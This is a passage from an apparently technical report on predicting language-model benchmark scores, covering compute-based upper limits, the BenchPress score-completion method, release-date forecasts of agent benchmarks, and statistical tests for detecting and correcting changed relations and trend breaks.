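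An error within 2 points is a fairly loose standard. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the error can never be above +2 points, even if the curve is far too high. An error of −2 points means that 4% of the newer models scored above the curve, twice as many as intended. The pinball loss is more informative because it also penalises a curve that is too high, though only lightly. On newer models, the sigmoid's loss was 21% lower than the flat line's, so compute helped predict their scores. It was also 21% higher than on the models used for fitting, so the curves lost some accuracy within a quarter.

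Many of the newer models were also built on base models from the previous period. Zhang and colleagues list every base model used by at least ten models in a period. Among the newer models built on the listed base models, 57% in the first test and 59% in the second used one that was also on the previous period's list. In the third test, at least four-fifths did. The tests therefore mostly measured whether a quarter's progress in post-training changed the best score attainable from existing base models. They are much weaker evidence about new pretraining data or architectures.

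They provide almost no evidence about mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Every base model in the list is dense, so there was no need to choose between active and total parameters. Zhang and colleagues later evaluated a few MoE models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, but they do not state how they counted these models' compute.

#### Where post-training makes the most difference

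Post-training raises scores most on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks with unstable curves. Base models score far below the upper edge for their compute on these two benchmarks, but close to it on MMLU-Pro. If a score depends mainly on what happens after pretraining, better post-training should move the curve.

This may also explain an apparent conflict with Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who found that newer base models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same compute. The curves in the quarterly tests follow the best of many fine-tuned versions. Some of those were probably trained on the test format even when their base model is old, so a new base model already trained on it has less of an advantage. The two studies also cover different dates and different versions of the test.

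To measure change at a fixed model size, Zhang and colleagues fitted another model with the number of parameters as its input. The logit of the 0.98 quantile depends on the logarithm of that number and on release date, and the effect of size can differ between an early and a late period. They fitted it to the leaderboard and their own newer evaluations together. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it gives these upper limits:

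| Benchmark | Earliest date | Latest date | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 | 1.8 |

Added compute could explain most of the rise on MMLU-Pro, even though the curve barely moved between quarters. The table holds the number of parameters fixed but not compute, and developers now train models of a given size on far more text. Llama 2 13B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. A model of that size trained on the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for Qwen2.5 would take nine times as much. On the hypothetical curve that rises 1.5 logits for every tenfold increase in compute, a ninefold increase would add 1.4 logits. That is most of the change on MMLU-Pro but less than a quarter of the change on MATH.

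The early figures are less certain than the late ones. The fitted effect of size on MMLU-Pro is zero in the early period, which is implausible because larger models clearly do better on the test in the later period. This suggests that the early data were too sparse or too varied to estimate the effect well.

The change in mathematics is too large for this to matter much. It also affects the estimate of 0.54 on MATH Level 5 for 10²⁴ FLOPs, because that estimate comes from a curve fitted to all periods together. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about that much compute, yet the size-based estimate for the latest models is 0.94. The two fits use different data and inputs, so the 40-point gap only roughly indicates how outdated the curve may be.

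#### A longer test, and other collections of scores

In the longest check, Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on 2,400 open models that were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and were not on the leaderboard. These included new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, whose base models the leaderboard did not cover. The old curves still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks. MATH Level 5 was again the main exception, but its best scores had risen mostly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise among smaller models.

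This is encouraging for anyone who needs an upper limit, but a curve that no new model beats could still be much too high. Planners who want the likely score of a particular model need a different prediction, since most post-trained models score below the curve, some by a wide margin.

The results were worse on an older version of the leaderboard with different benchmarks. The upper limits on GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose sharply between the first two periods, and by the third all the benchmarks were saturated. After that, more compute brought little or no improvement except on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to old tests or severe contamination.

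For leading models, including closed ones with known or estimated compute, scores on graduate-level science questions again followed a roughly sigmoid curve as compute increased. These models' scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME exam did not rise with compute. Compute is therefore a reasonable input for predicting the best score in science or general knowledge over a short period, but a poor one for mathematics.

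### BenchPress and scores from other benchmarks

BenchPress, a predictor built by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, fills in the missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. It doesn't need compute, model size or access to the model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but had only 7.6% of the possible scores. They merged near-duplicates and kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which left 2,604 scores, or 23.3% of those possible in the smaller table.

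The calculation begins by converting percentages to logits and rescaling each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. BenchPress then predicts the rescaled score of model m on benchmark b as

x_mb ≈ x̄_m + x̄_b − x̄ + u_m1·v_b1 + u_m2·v_b2,

where x̄_m is the model's average over its known scores, x̄_b is the benchmark's average, x̄ is the average of the whole table, and the last two terms are a correction from two latent factors. Because the rescaling has already set each benchmark's average to zero, the prediction is essentially the model's average standing plus the correction.

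Suppose a benchmark has an average logit of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. BenchPress would predict a score of 73% for a model that is usually one standard deviation above average. If the two factors indicate that the model is 0.3 standard deviations weaker on tests of this kind, the prediction falls to 67%. BenchPress finds the factors by solving for the model values u with the benchmark values v fixed, then solving for v with u fixed, and repeating. A penalty on large values prevents it from fitting noise, and it averages the results from ten random starting points.

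When Zeng and Papailiopoulos decomposed the completed table, the largest factor was general capability, on which all 133 benchmarks had the same sign. The second separated long-document and coding tests from web-search and competition mathematics tests. They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no missing scores. Those parts are small, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. One has 13 benchmarks but only 6 models, so five factors would explain all of its variation.

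A test on newer models gives better evidence for two factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the 17 newest models from the table, then took each one separately and predicted a third of its scores from its other scores and the older models. Two factors still gave the lowest error in logits. One, two and three factors did about equally well without the logit conversion.

#### The test on 27 later models

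For a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed one, five or ten of the model's scores at random (the seed scores), and predicted the rest. The median error for the typical model was 9.20 points with one seed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

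Part of this improvement is an effect of the arithmetic, because the calculation counts every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. The effect is largest for models with few scores:

| Model | Known scores | Error with 1 seed | Error with 5 seeds | Error with 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
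| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Ten of Grok 3 Beta's 21 scores were revealed to BenchPress, and these count as errors of zero. The median error is the eleventh smallest, so it is the smallest error among the scores that BenchPress actually had to predict. The 0.5-point figure is therefore the error of its best prediction for that model, not a typical one. For a model with 34 scores, the median count among the 27 models, revealing ten scores puts the median error at about the 30th percentile of the errors on the scores it had to predict.

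One can estimate the medians for hidden scores alone by assuming a shape for the distribution of errors. If each model's errors are normally distributed around zero, the medians are about 9.4, 5.9 and 5.1 points with one, five and ten seed scores. If the absolute errors follow an exponential distribution, which allows for more large misses, the medians are about 9.4, 6.2 and 5.5. Under either assumption, going from one seed score to ten improves the predictions by about 4 points instead of 6.6, so between a third and two-fifths of the reported fall is mechanical. Going from five to ten improves them by less than a point, compared with 2.3 points in the published medians.

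These corrected figures fit the results for the three models with the most scores, which the zeros affect least. They also make BenchPress more useful in one respect, because a forecaster can stop after about five tests without losing much accuracy.

The test may still be easier than a real forecast. It excludes newer models from the table, but it doesn't appear to exclude scores that evaluators measured later on the older models. When predicting GPT-5, BenchPress could use an older model's result on a benchmark that came out after GPT-5. The error figures also omit hidden scores for which BenchPress gave no usable prediction. These could include scores on benchmarks on which no older model had been tested, where a forecaster would most want help.

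#### Which models are easier to predict

BenchPress predicted new models' scores more accurately when it learned from more recent models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their 84 models by release date and divided them into thirds. They then used BenchPress to predict scores for the newest third, given three seed scores for each model. Its predictions were more accurate when it had learned from the middle third than from the oldest (p = 0.002). Both training groups had about 28 models, so the number of models doesn't explain the difference.

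This supports the idea that relations between benchmarks change over time, but it has other possible explanations. The middle third probably includes more models close in strength to the newest ones and more scores on the benchmarks developers now use. A forecaster would refit the table in either case, but the old scores would be misleading only if the relations had changed.

Removing a model's closest peers, those whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with its own, also made predictions worse, but removing other models from the same developer had no clear effect. A new model can therefore be easy to predict if its strengths resemble those of existing models, even when its developer is unfamiliar. A familiar developer's first model of a new kind can still be hard to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress is unreliable for a model without a close match in the table,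 and they also built a reliability score for individual predictions.

Models with higher scores were also easier to predict. This may partly explain why reasoning models were easier to predict, since they tend to be newer and stronger.

BenchPress also had a lower median error than an adapted version of the observational scaling laws of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (4.63 points against 5.94) when half of each model's scores were hidden at random. The adapted version used only the eight benchmarks with the most scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos expect the older method to be better suited than BenchPress to predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone.

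A language model can also make these predictions, but it is hard to backtest. Given a model's name and the scores of five similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points on the same hidden scores. With the names removed, its error rose to 4.70 points. The names may help GPT-5.5 reason about a model's strengths, or they may help it recall scores from its training data, and recall would not help it predict the scores of future models.

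#### The August 2026 update

In August 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos updated the table to 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 4,905 scores. The same recipe had a median error of 4.43 points, down from 4.63 in May, although the new table was only 15% full. No other method had a lower median error. On two independent collections of scores, HELM and Every Eval Ever, the recipe had median errors of 2.87 and 2.89 points, compared with 4.12 and 7.00 for guessing each benchmark's median.

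All these results come from hiding scores at random and refitting the table with two factors. The update therefore confirms that the method works with newer data, but it doesn't test whether factors fitted in May predict the scores of models released by August, or whether the new models need a third factor, a possibility that Zeng and Papailiopoulos raise.

### Forecasts from release dates

Forecasts for models that don't exist yet have to start from release dates or compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict the best score at a future date or level of compute.

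Two of the six methods fit a sigmoid directly to release date or to the logarithm of training compute. The other four first fit a straight line from date or compute to a general measure of capability, then a sigmoid from that measure to the benchmark. The general measure is either a model's Chatbot Arena rating or the first principal component of its scores on several benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues adjusted the compute figures for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text, because these models would otherwise appear less efficient than they are.

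For the backtest they used 38 models that had both Chatbot Arena ratings and scores on the six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. They measured errors only for record-setting models, those that scored higher than every model with an earlier date or less compute. The table gives root mean square errors in percentage points:

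| Input | Direct | Through Chatbot Arena rating | Through first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably predicted better than compute in the two-step methods because it also reflects better data and training methods, which a developer can adopt without using more compute. But the ranking is uncertain because few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months.

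These errors look larger than BenchPress's partly because they are root mean squares, which give large misses more weight than medians do. If the errors were normally distributed, 8.2 points would correspond to a median error of about 5.5, similar to BenchPress's with five or ten seed scores. But the two tests use different models and benchmarks, and BenchPress's test included ordinary models as well as record-setting ones.

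#### The forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast scores on three agentic benchmarks. They chose this method over the slightly more accurate one because nearly all leading models had a rating, whereas many lacked the benchmark scores that the other method needed. For benchmarks with enough data, they made two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast assumes a simple agent with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast uses the best published results, from agents whose developers had adapted the prompts and tools to the benchmark.

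| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best published agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, expert level = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

Elsewhere the paper gives the SWE-bench Verified forecasts as 55% and 85%, a small difference compared with their uncertainty. Its 95% interval for when the best agents would reach 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

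Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was among the leading models on SWE-bench Verified at the turn of the year. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9%, so the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points, or 0.5 logits, too high. On the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent with only a command line, the same model scored about 74%, which is 20 points, or 0.9 logits, above the forecast for simple agents. This second comparison is approximate because the leaderboard's agent had different tools and limits from the one in the forecast.

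The forecasts implied a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents, but the two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 differed by only about 7. Agent software had mattered much more in the earlier data, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one. Newer models may need less help because their developers train them to reason and to use tools. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, as it was for simple agents, and that nearly all their data came from models without reasoning training.

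Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified probably help explain why the 87% forecast was too high. The forecast used a sigmoid that assumed a perfect agent would score 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved everything correctly but failed all of those tests would score about 84%.

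Models can score above this limit because, as the audit also found, leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the published solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. A forecast can therefore look too high because of flawed tests or too low because of leaked solutions, so an 80.9% score doesn't show whether the forecast of programming skill was right.

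#### A forecast by experts

Human forecasters have also underestimated recent progress on at least one programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, asked them to predict scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming tasks. The median forecast was 14%, but models reached 33%. The error was 19 points, or 1.1 logits, slightly larger than the error for simple agents on SWE-bench Verified.

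Competitive programming is well suited to reasoning training. The experts may have given that too little weight, or they may have expected slower progress in general. One question isn't enough to tell which. It also isn't enough to judge whether experts are better or worse than fitted curves, because the expert forecasts and the curve forecasts were for different tests.

### Which changes moved scores most

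None of the backtests applies each kind of training change to the same models and measures the same predictor's errors, which would be the best way to compare the changes. Experiments that changed mainly one thing allow a rough ranking if their results are converted to logits.

| Change | Test | Effect on the score | In logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different harness, same model and effort setting (GPT-6 Astra at low effort) | ARC-AGI-3 | 17.5% to 98.0% | 5.4 |
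| RLHF (GPT-3) | TruthfulQA | 25.1% to 75.2% | 2.2 |
| Reasoning training on mathematics (Qwen3-14B, two experiments) | AIME 2024 | 13.0% to 55.7%, and 15.7% to 33.5% | 2.1 and 1.0 |
| Better agent software (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | SWE-bench Verified | about 33% to 62.2% | 1.2 |
| Newer base models at equal compute, mostly because of practice | GSM8K | 19.1 points higher | about 0.8 near 50% |
| Newer base models at equal compute, mostly because of practice | MMLU | 7.3 points higher | about 0.3 near 50% |
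| RLHF (GPT-4) | multiple-choice exams | 73.7% to 74.0% | 0.02 |

Changes in test conditions have the largest effects in the table, although the harness result is an extreme case. RLHF's effects rank near both the top and the bottom, so the choice of benchmark matters at least as much as the kind of training. Reasoning training and practice on test tasks fall in between. The upper limit on MATH Level 5 for 13-billion-parameter models rose by 6.2 logits, which is larger than any effect in the table, but this rise doesn't belong in the ranking because it combines several years of changes in data, compute and post-training.

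It is hard to tell how MoE designs affect these predictions. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues compared training text and architectures but included no MoE models. The 2-logit error comes from mistakenly entering total parameters in a compute formula, so it doesn't show how the design affects a model's score.

The ranking would also differ between predictors. Changes that raise one benchmark score and not the other do the most damage to predictions between benchmarks. For instance, the two mathematics-trained models that Cheng and colleagues compared had almost equal MATH500 scores but differed by 0.9 logits in programming, three times the effect of newer training data on MMLU.

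## How to detect that a relation has changed

The most direct way to check an old relation is to freeze the predictor and compare its predictions with the scores of models released later. Refitting it first would pull its predictions towards the new scores and hide part of the error. Other methods test for a bend in a long-term trend or a new pattern in a whole table of scores. These methods need very different numbers of new models, and each can give a positive result for more than one reason.

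### Residuals by release date and training method

For this test, the forecaster needs the frozen predictor, some new models' scores, and each model's release date and training method. The forecaster calculates the residuals in logits and averages them within each group. If earlier models scattered around the predictions with a standard deviation of s, the average of n new residuals has a standard error of about s/√n. For example, if s is 0.5 logits and nine new reasoning models have an average residual of −0.4, the standard error is 0.17 and the average is 2.4 standard errors below zero. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

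To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d at the 5% significance level, a forecaster needs about 7.8·(s/d)² new models, where s is the scatter in the old data. That is about 8 models if the shift is as large as the scatter and about 31 if it is half as large.

Anthropic made a check of this kind in 2026, using its own version of the Epoch index, calculated from internal benchmark results. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the figures. Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, scored 1.0 point above the line, which is within the range of error. The residuals suggest that Mythos Preview was unusual, not that every Anthropic model changed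 from then on.

The effects of release date and training method are hard to separate because developers adopted reasoning training at around the same time. Comparing models released close together helps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, and GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, came out three days apart in February 2025. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives them 141.6 and 137.2 points. A predictor based only on release date would give both nearly the same score. But the two scores' uncertainty intervals overlap, and the models differ in size and developer, so a forecaster would need many such pairs to attribute the gap to reasoning training.

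Testing many benchmarks also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, a forecaster who checks 20 unchanged relations should expect about one to look changed. Anthropic checked for a similar problem with its index, that every new model might look like a break when it first appears. It used a walk-forward analysis, which repeated the calculation for each past release date using only the data available then.

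### Coverage of a predicted limit

If a forecast sets a 98% upper limit on scores, about 2 of 100 new models should score above it. If the limit is accurate and the models are independent, the number above it follows a binomial distribution. Nine or more of the 100 would then exceed the limit about once in 5,000 trials, and four or more would exceed it about once in seven. Four models above the limit, a coverage error of −2 points, are therefore weak evidence of a change.

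Variants of one base model are not independent observations, because they share most of what the base model learned. In the boundary study by Zhang and colleagues, they also share one compute figure and therefore one limit.

Suppose that 100 new models are ten variants each of ten base models, and that all variants of a base model fall on the same side of the limit. If the limit is accurate, an average of 2% of models still exceed it, but in groups of ten. Nine or more models then exceed it whenever the variants of at least one base model do, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Real variants differ more than this, so the true probability is between 1 in 5,000, the figure for independent models, and about 1 in 5.

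The forecaster should therefore check how many base models the nine come from. If each was built on a different base model, they are strong evidence that the limit has moved, but if all nine share one, they are mostly evidence that this base model is good. To quantify the uncertainty, the forecaster can draw base models at random with replacement, keeping all the variants of each, and recalculate the coverage, repeating this many times.

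Zhang and colleagues also calculate coverage within separate ranges of compute, since a limit can be accurate for small models and too low for large ones. These figures are less stable. In a range with 20 models, one model above the limit gives a coverage error of −3 points, and even when the limit is accurate, at least one of 20 independent models will exceed it a third of the time.

Coverage also depends on which models people submit. If a leaderboard receives many more weak fine-tuned models, the share above the limit falls even if the best models have improved, which can hide a real change.

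Testing whether a relation has changed takes fewer new models with an 80% prediction interval than with a 98% limit, because more models should fall outside the interval. If the relation hasn't changed, about 4 of 20 independent new models should fall outside, and 9 or more would do so only about 1% of the time. Scores above and below the interval both count, so this test can also detect predictions that are too high.

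### A shift between two mathematics tests

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models released after the AIME 2025 exam did better on it than their scores on the older MATH-500 would suggest. This could happen if developers had trained on the AIME questions after they became public. If both scores follow sigmoid curves in compute, their logits should lie roughly on a straight line, which leads to the regression

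logit(AIME 2025) = α + β·logit(MATH-500) + γ·New + error.

New is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025, the date of the AIME, and 0 for earlier ones. A positive γ means that later models do better on the AIME than earlier models with the same MATH-500 score. Leaked AIME questions could have helped only the later models, while leaked MATH-500 questions could have helped any of the models, since all of them came out after MATH-500.

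The regression used 90 models whose MATH-500 scores fall in the range that the two groups share. The estimate of γ was positive, with a p-value of 0.15. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIME scores show no clear sign of inflation overall, but they can't rule out modest contamination.

#### What the result can exclude

If the test was two-sided, a p-value of 0.15 means the estimate is 1.44 times its standard error. The 95% interval then runs from −0.36 to 2.36 times the estimate, so the true shift could be more than twice as large as estimated.

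Converting this into points requires an assumption about how widely models scatter around the line. The two Qwen models that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics had almost equal MATH500 scores but were 1.2 logits apart on AIME 2024, so a standard deviation of 0.8 logits seems plausible. With 45 models in each group, the estimate of γ would be 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.17 and a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.57.

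At the upper end of the interval, a model that would have scored 50% without a shift scores 64%, or about 4 more of the exam's 30 problems. Under these assumptions, the result rules out an average shift of one logit, which would raise 50% to 73%, but not a shift of half a logit. The interval would be wider if the groups were unequal or if later models also had much higher MATH-500 scores.

We can infer even less about individual models from this result, because γ is an average. If 9 of the 45 later models had been trained on the questions and gained 1.2 logits each, while the others gained nothing, γ would be 0.24, the same as the estimate in this example.

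#### Other reasons for a shift

A positive γ would not have proved contamination, because later models may spend more computation on each answer. This could help more on the AIME than on MATH-500, where strong models have little room to improve. γ can also be near zero despite contamination. If later models had seen more of the MATH-500 questions as well, both scores would be too high and the line might not appear to move. Some models released shortly after the exam had probably finished training before it, which would also reduce the estimated shift.

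The same regression can test for other changes. If New is 1 for mixture-of-experts models, or for models with reasoning training, γ measures how far that group departs from the old relation. Adding a term for New multiplied by logit(MATH-500) tests whether the slope has changed too, though this takes more data.

### A break in the trend of an index

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its capabilities index. It used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept only those that set a new record, which left 17 points. It then fitted a line that can bend once:

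index = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t_break).

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. The second slope is 1.85 times the first, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared the two with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. The bent line scored 43.6 and the straight line 48.8 (lower is better), an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend. That ratio probably overstates the evidence, because 17 data points are very few for a model with four parameters. The usual small-sample correction reduces the AIC difference from 5.2 to about 2.7 and the evidence ratio to about 4.

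Epoch also resampled the models and repeated the fit many times, which gave these 90% intervals:

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

It is therefore fairly clear that the index rose faster in the later period, but it is unclear when the change began or how large it was. The early slope is especially uncertain because only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those came between December 2021 and March 2022. The record rose by only 1.5 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, so the later period may look fast partly because it followed a slow year. However, Epoch found much the same result when it excluded models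 from before 2023.

#### A bend or a jump

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first one in its table, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, after the end of the interval for the break date. This may be because the fitted line can change slope but not jump, so if reasoning training raised scores suddenly in late 2024, the best-fitting break would come earlier. The table behind the fit also dates a Gemini 1.5 Pro record to May 2024, while a later version, Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, assigns it to a separate September release, which would probably move the estimated break later.

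Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for a jump by comparing eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, an exponential, and two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later results, then added one more observation to the fit and repeated. The main measure was the prediction error over the following six months, so a more flexible curve did better only if it predicted later results more accurately.

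The two separate lines performed best across three measures: the Epoch index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics scores. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain. Reasoning training, more compute at answer time and visible chains of reasoning arrived within the same few months, so the test can't separate their effects.

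#### A changed mix of benchmarks

The Epoch index combines different benchmarks in different years. Older models mostly have scores on tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA, while many of the newer tests involve mathematics, programming or long agentic tasks, which suit reasoning training. If these tests make up a growing share of the data, the index can rise faster without an equal improvement in other skills.

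A fourth measure in Epoch's 2026 comparison, WeirdML, gives some support to this explanation. In WeirdML, a model has five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools, and a single straight line predicted the results best. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, by about 40% according to Epoch's earlier analysis. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that both accelerations may come from a shared measurement artefact, and so may not confirm each other. The intervals on the Epoch scale depend on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 120 to 130 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch's current index also includes METR's horizons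 among its 59 benchmarks, so the two measures are less independent.

A forecaster can test for a changed mix by refitting the index on different subsets of benchmarks, such as those without mathematics or code. If the break appears in only some subsets, a general change of pace is a poor explanation.

#### How soon a break becomes visible

In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect that the pace of progress had doubled within two to three months of the change. The simulated data had one sudden break, which is easier to find than a gradual change. Detecting a change in real data is likely to take longer, especially when few models set records.

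### Trend breaks in developers' system cards

Anthropic uses a very similar test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model). Anthropic's index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the break as before it, depending on which of three break dates Anthropic chose. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. To estimate the error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

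The test uses only models that set a record. Opus 4.7 returned almost to the old line, but it scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't directly affect the ratio. At that point, a single jump fit the data about as well as a faster trend. The two lead to very different forecasts, because a jump adds a fixed number of points to later models, while a steeper slope adds more each year.

Later results favour a faster trend. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November 2026 that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI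 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

METR's caveats are similar to those about Epoch's break. Infobae reports that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's overall range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, which is wider than the statistical interval. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

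The slopes before and after a bend also can't show what caused it. Anthropic attributed the gains up to Mythos Preview to human research, based mainly on interviews with the people involved. METR, which also interviewed staff, estimated with great uncertainty that about 80% of the later acceleration came from the use of AI in research.

### A growing number of latent factors

A new factor makes the residuals on related benchmarks rise and fall together. To look for one, the forecaster predicts each new model's scores from the old factors and calculates the correlations between residuals on different benchmarks.

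Small samples make a changed relation hard to detect. With 10 new models, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 30 it has to exceed 0.36. Ten benchmarks form 45 pairs, so about two will reach significance by chance even if none of the benchmarks are related. The forecaster should therefore analyse random tables of the same size for comparison. In a table of noise with 20 models and 10 benchmarks, the largest principal component typically explains about a quarter of the variation.

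A change in how widely models vary in capability can also look like a new factor. Suppose general capability has a variance of 4 among older models and everything else has a variance of 1, so general capability explains 80% of the variation. If newer models are closer in capability and the variance of general capability falls to 1, it explains only 50%, although every relation between benchmarks is unchanged. Comparing groups with a similar spread of capability avoids this problem.

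The number of factors can also depend on whether the analyst first accounts for model size. When Kearns did so, the dominant factor disappeared and his factor model fit the data better relative to its complexity. An analysis of older models can therefore be compared with one of newer models only if both treat size the same way.

Zhang and colleagues found that three components explained about 95% of the variation in their leaderboard scores, but only the first clearly rose with pretraining compute. If different developers' models began to differ more on the second or third, a compute curve could not predict the effect on scores, even though both components were already in the data.

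Epoch AI's 2025 essay on Claudiness describes a second factor that separates Claude models from most others. Claude models share a developer, so a dozen of them don't provide a dozen independent observations, just as variants of one base model don't in a coverage test. A forecaster can repeat the analysis without the Claude models. If the factor disappears, it may reflect one company's training choices. If it remains, models from other developers differ in the same way, and the factor is more likely to help predict a new developer's scores.

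None of these analyses compares the number of factors in successive generations of models under the same conditions. There is good evidence that more than one factor exists, but not that the number is growing.

### Which test to use

The table gives the rough number of models a forecaster needs if the observations are independent. The forecaster needs more if the models are variants of one base model or come from one developer.

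| Test | What it can reveal | New models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average residual | a moved relation; a bend outside the old range, if errors grow with model strength; changed measurement, if errors differ by harness | 8 for a shift as large as the old scatter, 31 for half that |
| Coverage of a 98% limit | a higher attainable score at the same compute | about 100, if the share above the limit rises from 2% to 9% |
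| Coverage of an 80% interval | any of the four causes, but not which one | about 20, if the share outside rises from 20% to 45% |
| Shift term between two benchmarks | a moved relation, including one caused by leaked questions | about 45, plus 45 older models, for a shift of half a logit |
| Break in a trend | a change of pace, or a changed mix of benchmarks | about 10 that set records (Epoch had 11 after its break) |
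| Correlated residuals across benchmarks | a new latent factor | at least 30, from several developers |

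## How to adjust predictions after a change

Correcting a prediction can take almost no work, if the forecaster only refits a line, or nearly as much work as running the whole test. Corrections that take less work rely on stronger assumptions about how the new model resembles older ones.

### Refitting on recent models

The easiest correction is to refit the same predictor on recent models only. In the earlier example with two imaginary benchmarks, older models followed logit(Y) = logit(X) − 1, which predicts 73.1% on Y for a new model that actually scores 50%. Suppose models trained the new way follow logit(Y) = logit(X) − 2. If the data contain 30 old-style and 10 new-style models, a line fitted to all 40 with the slope kept at 1 has a constant of −1.25 and predicts 67.9% for the same model. A line fitted only to the 10 new-style models predicts 50%.

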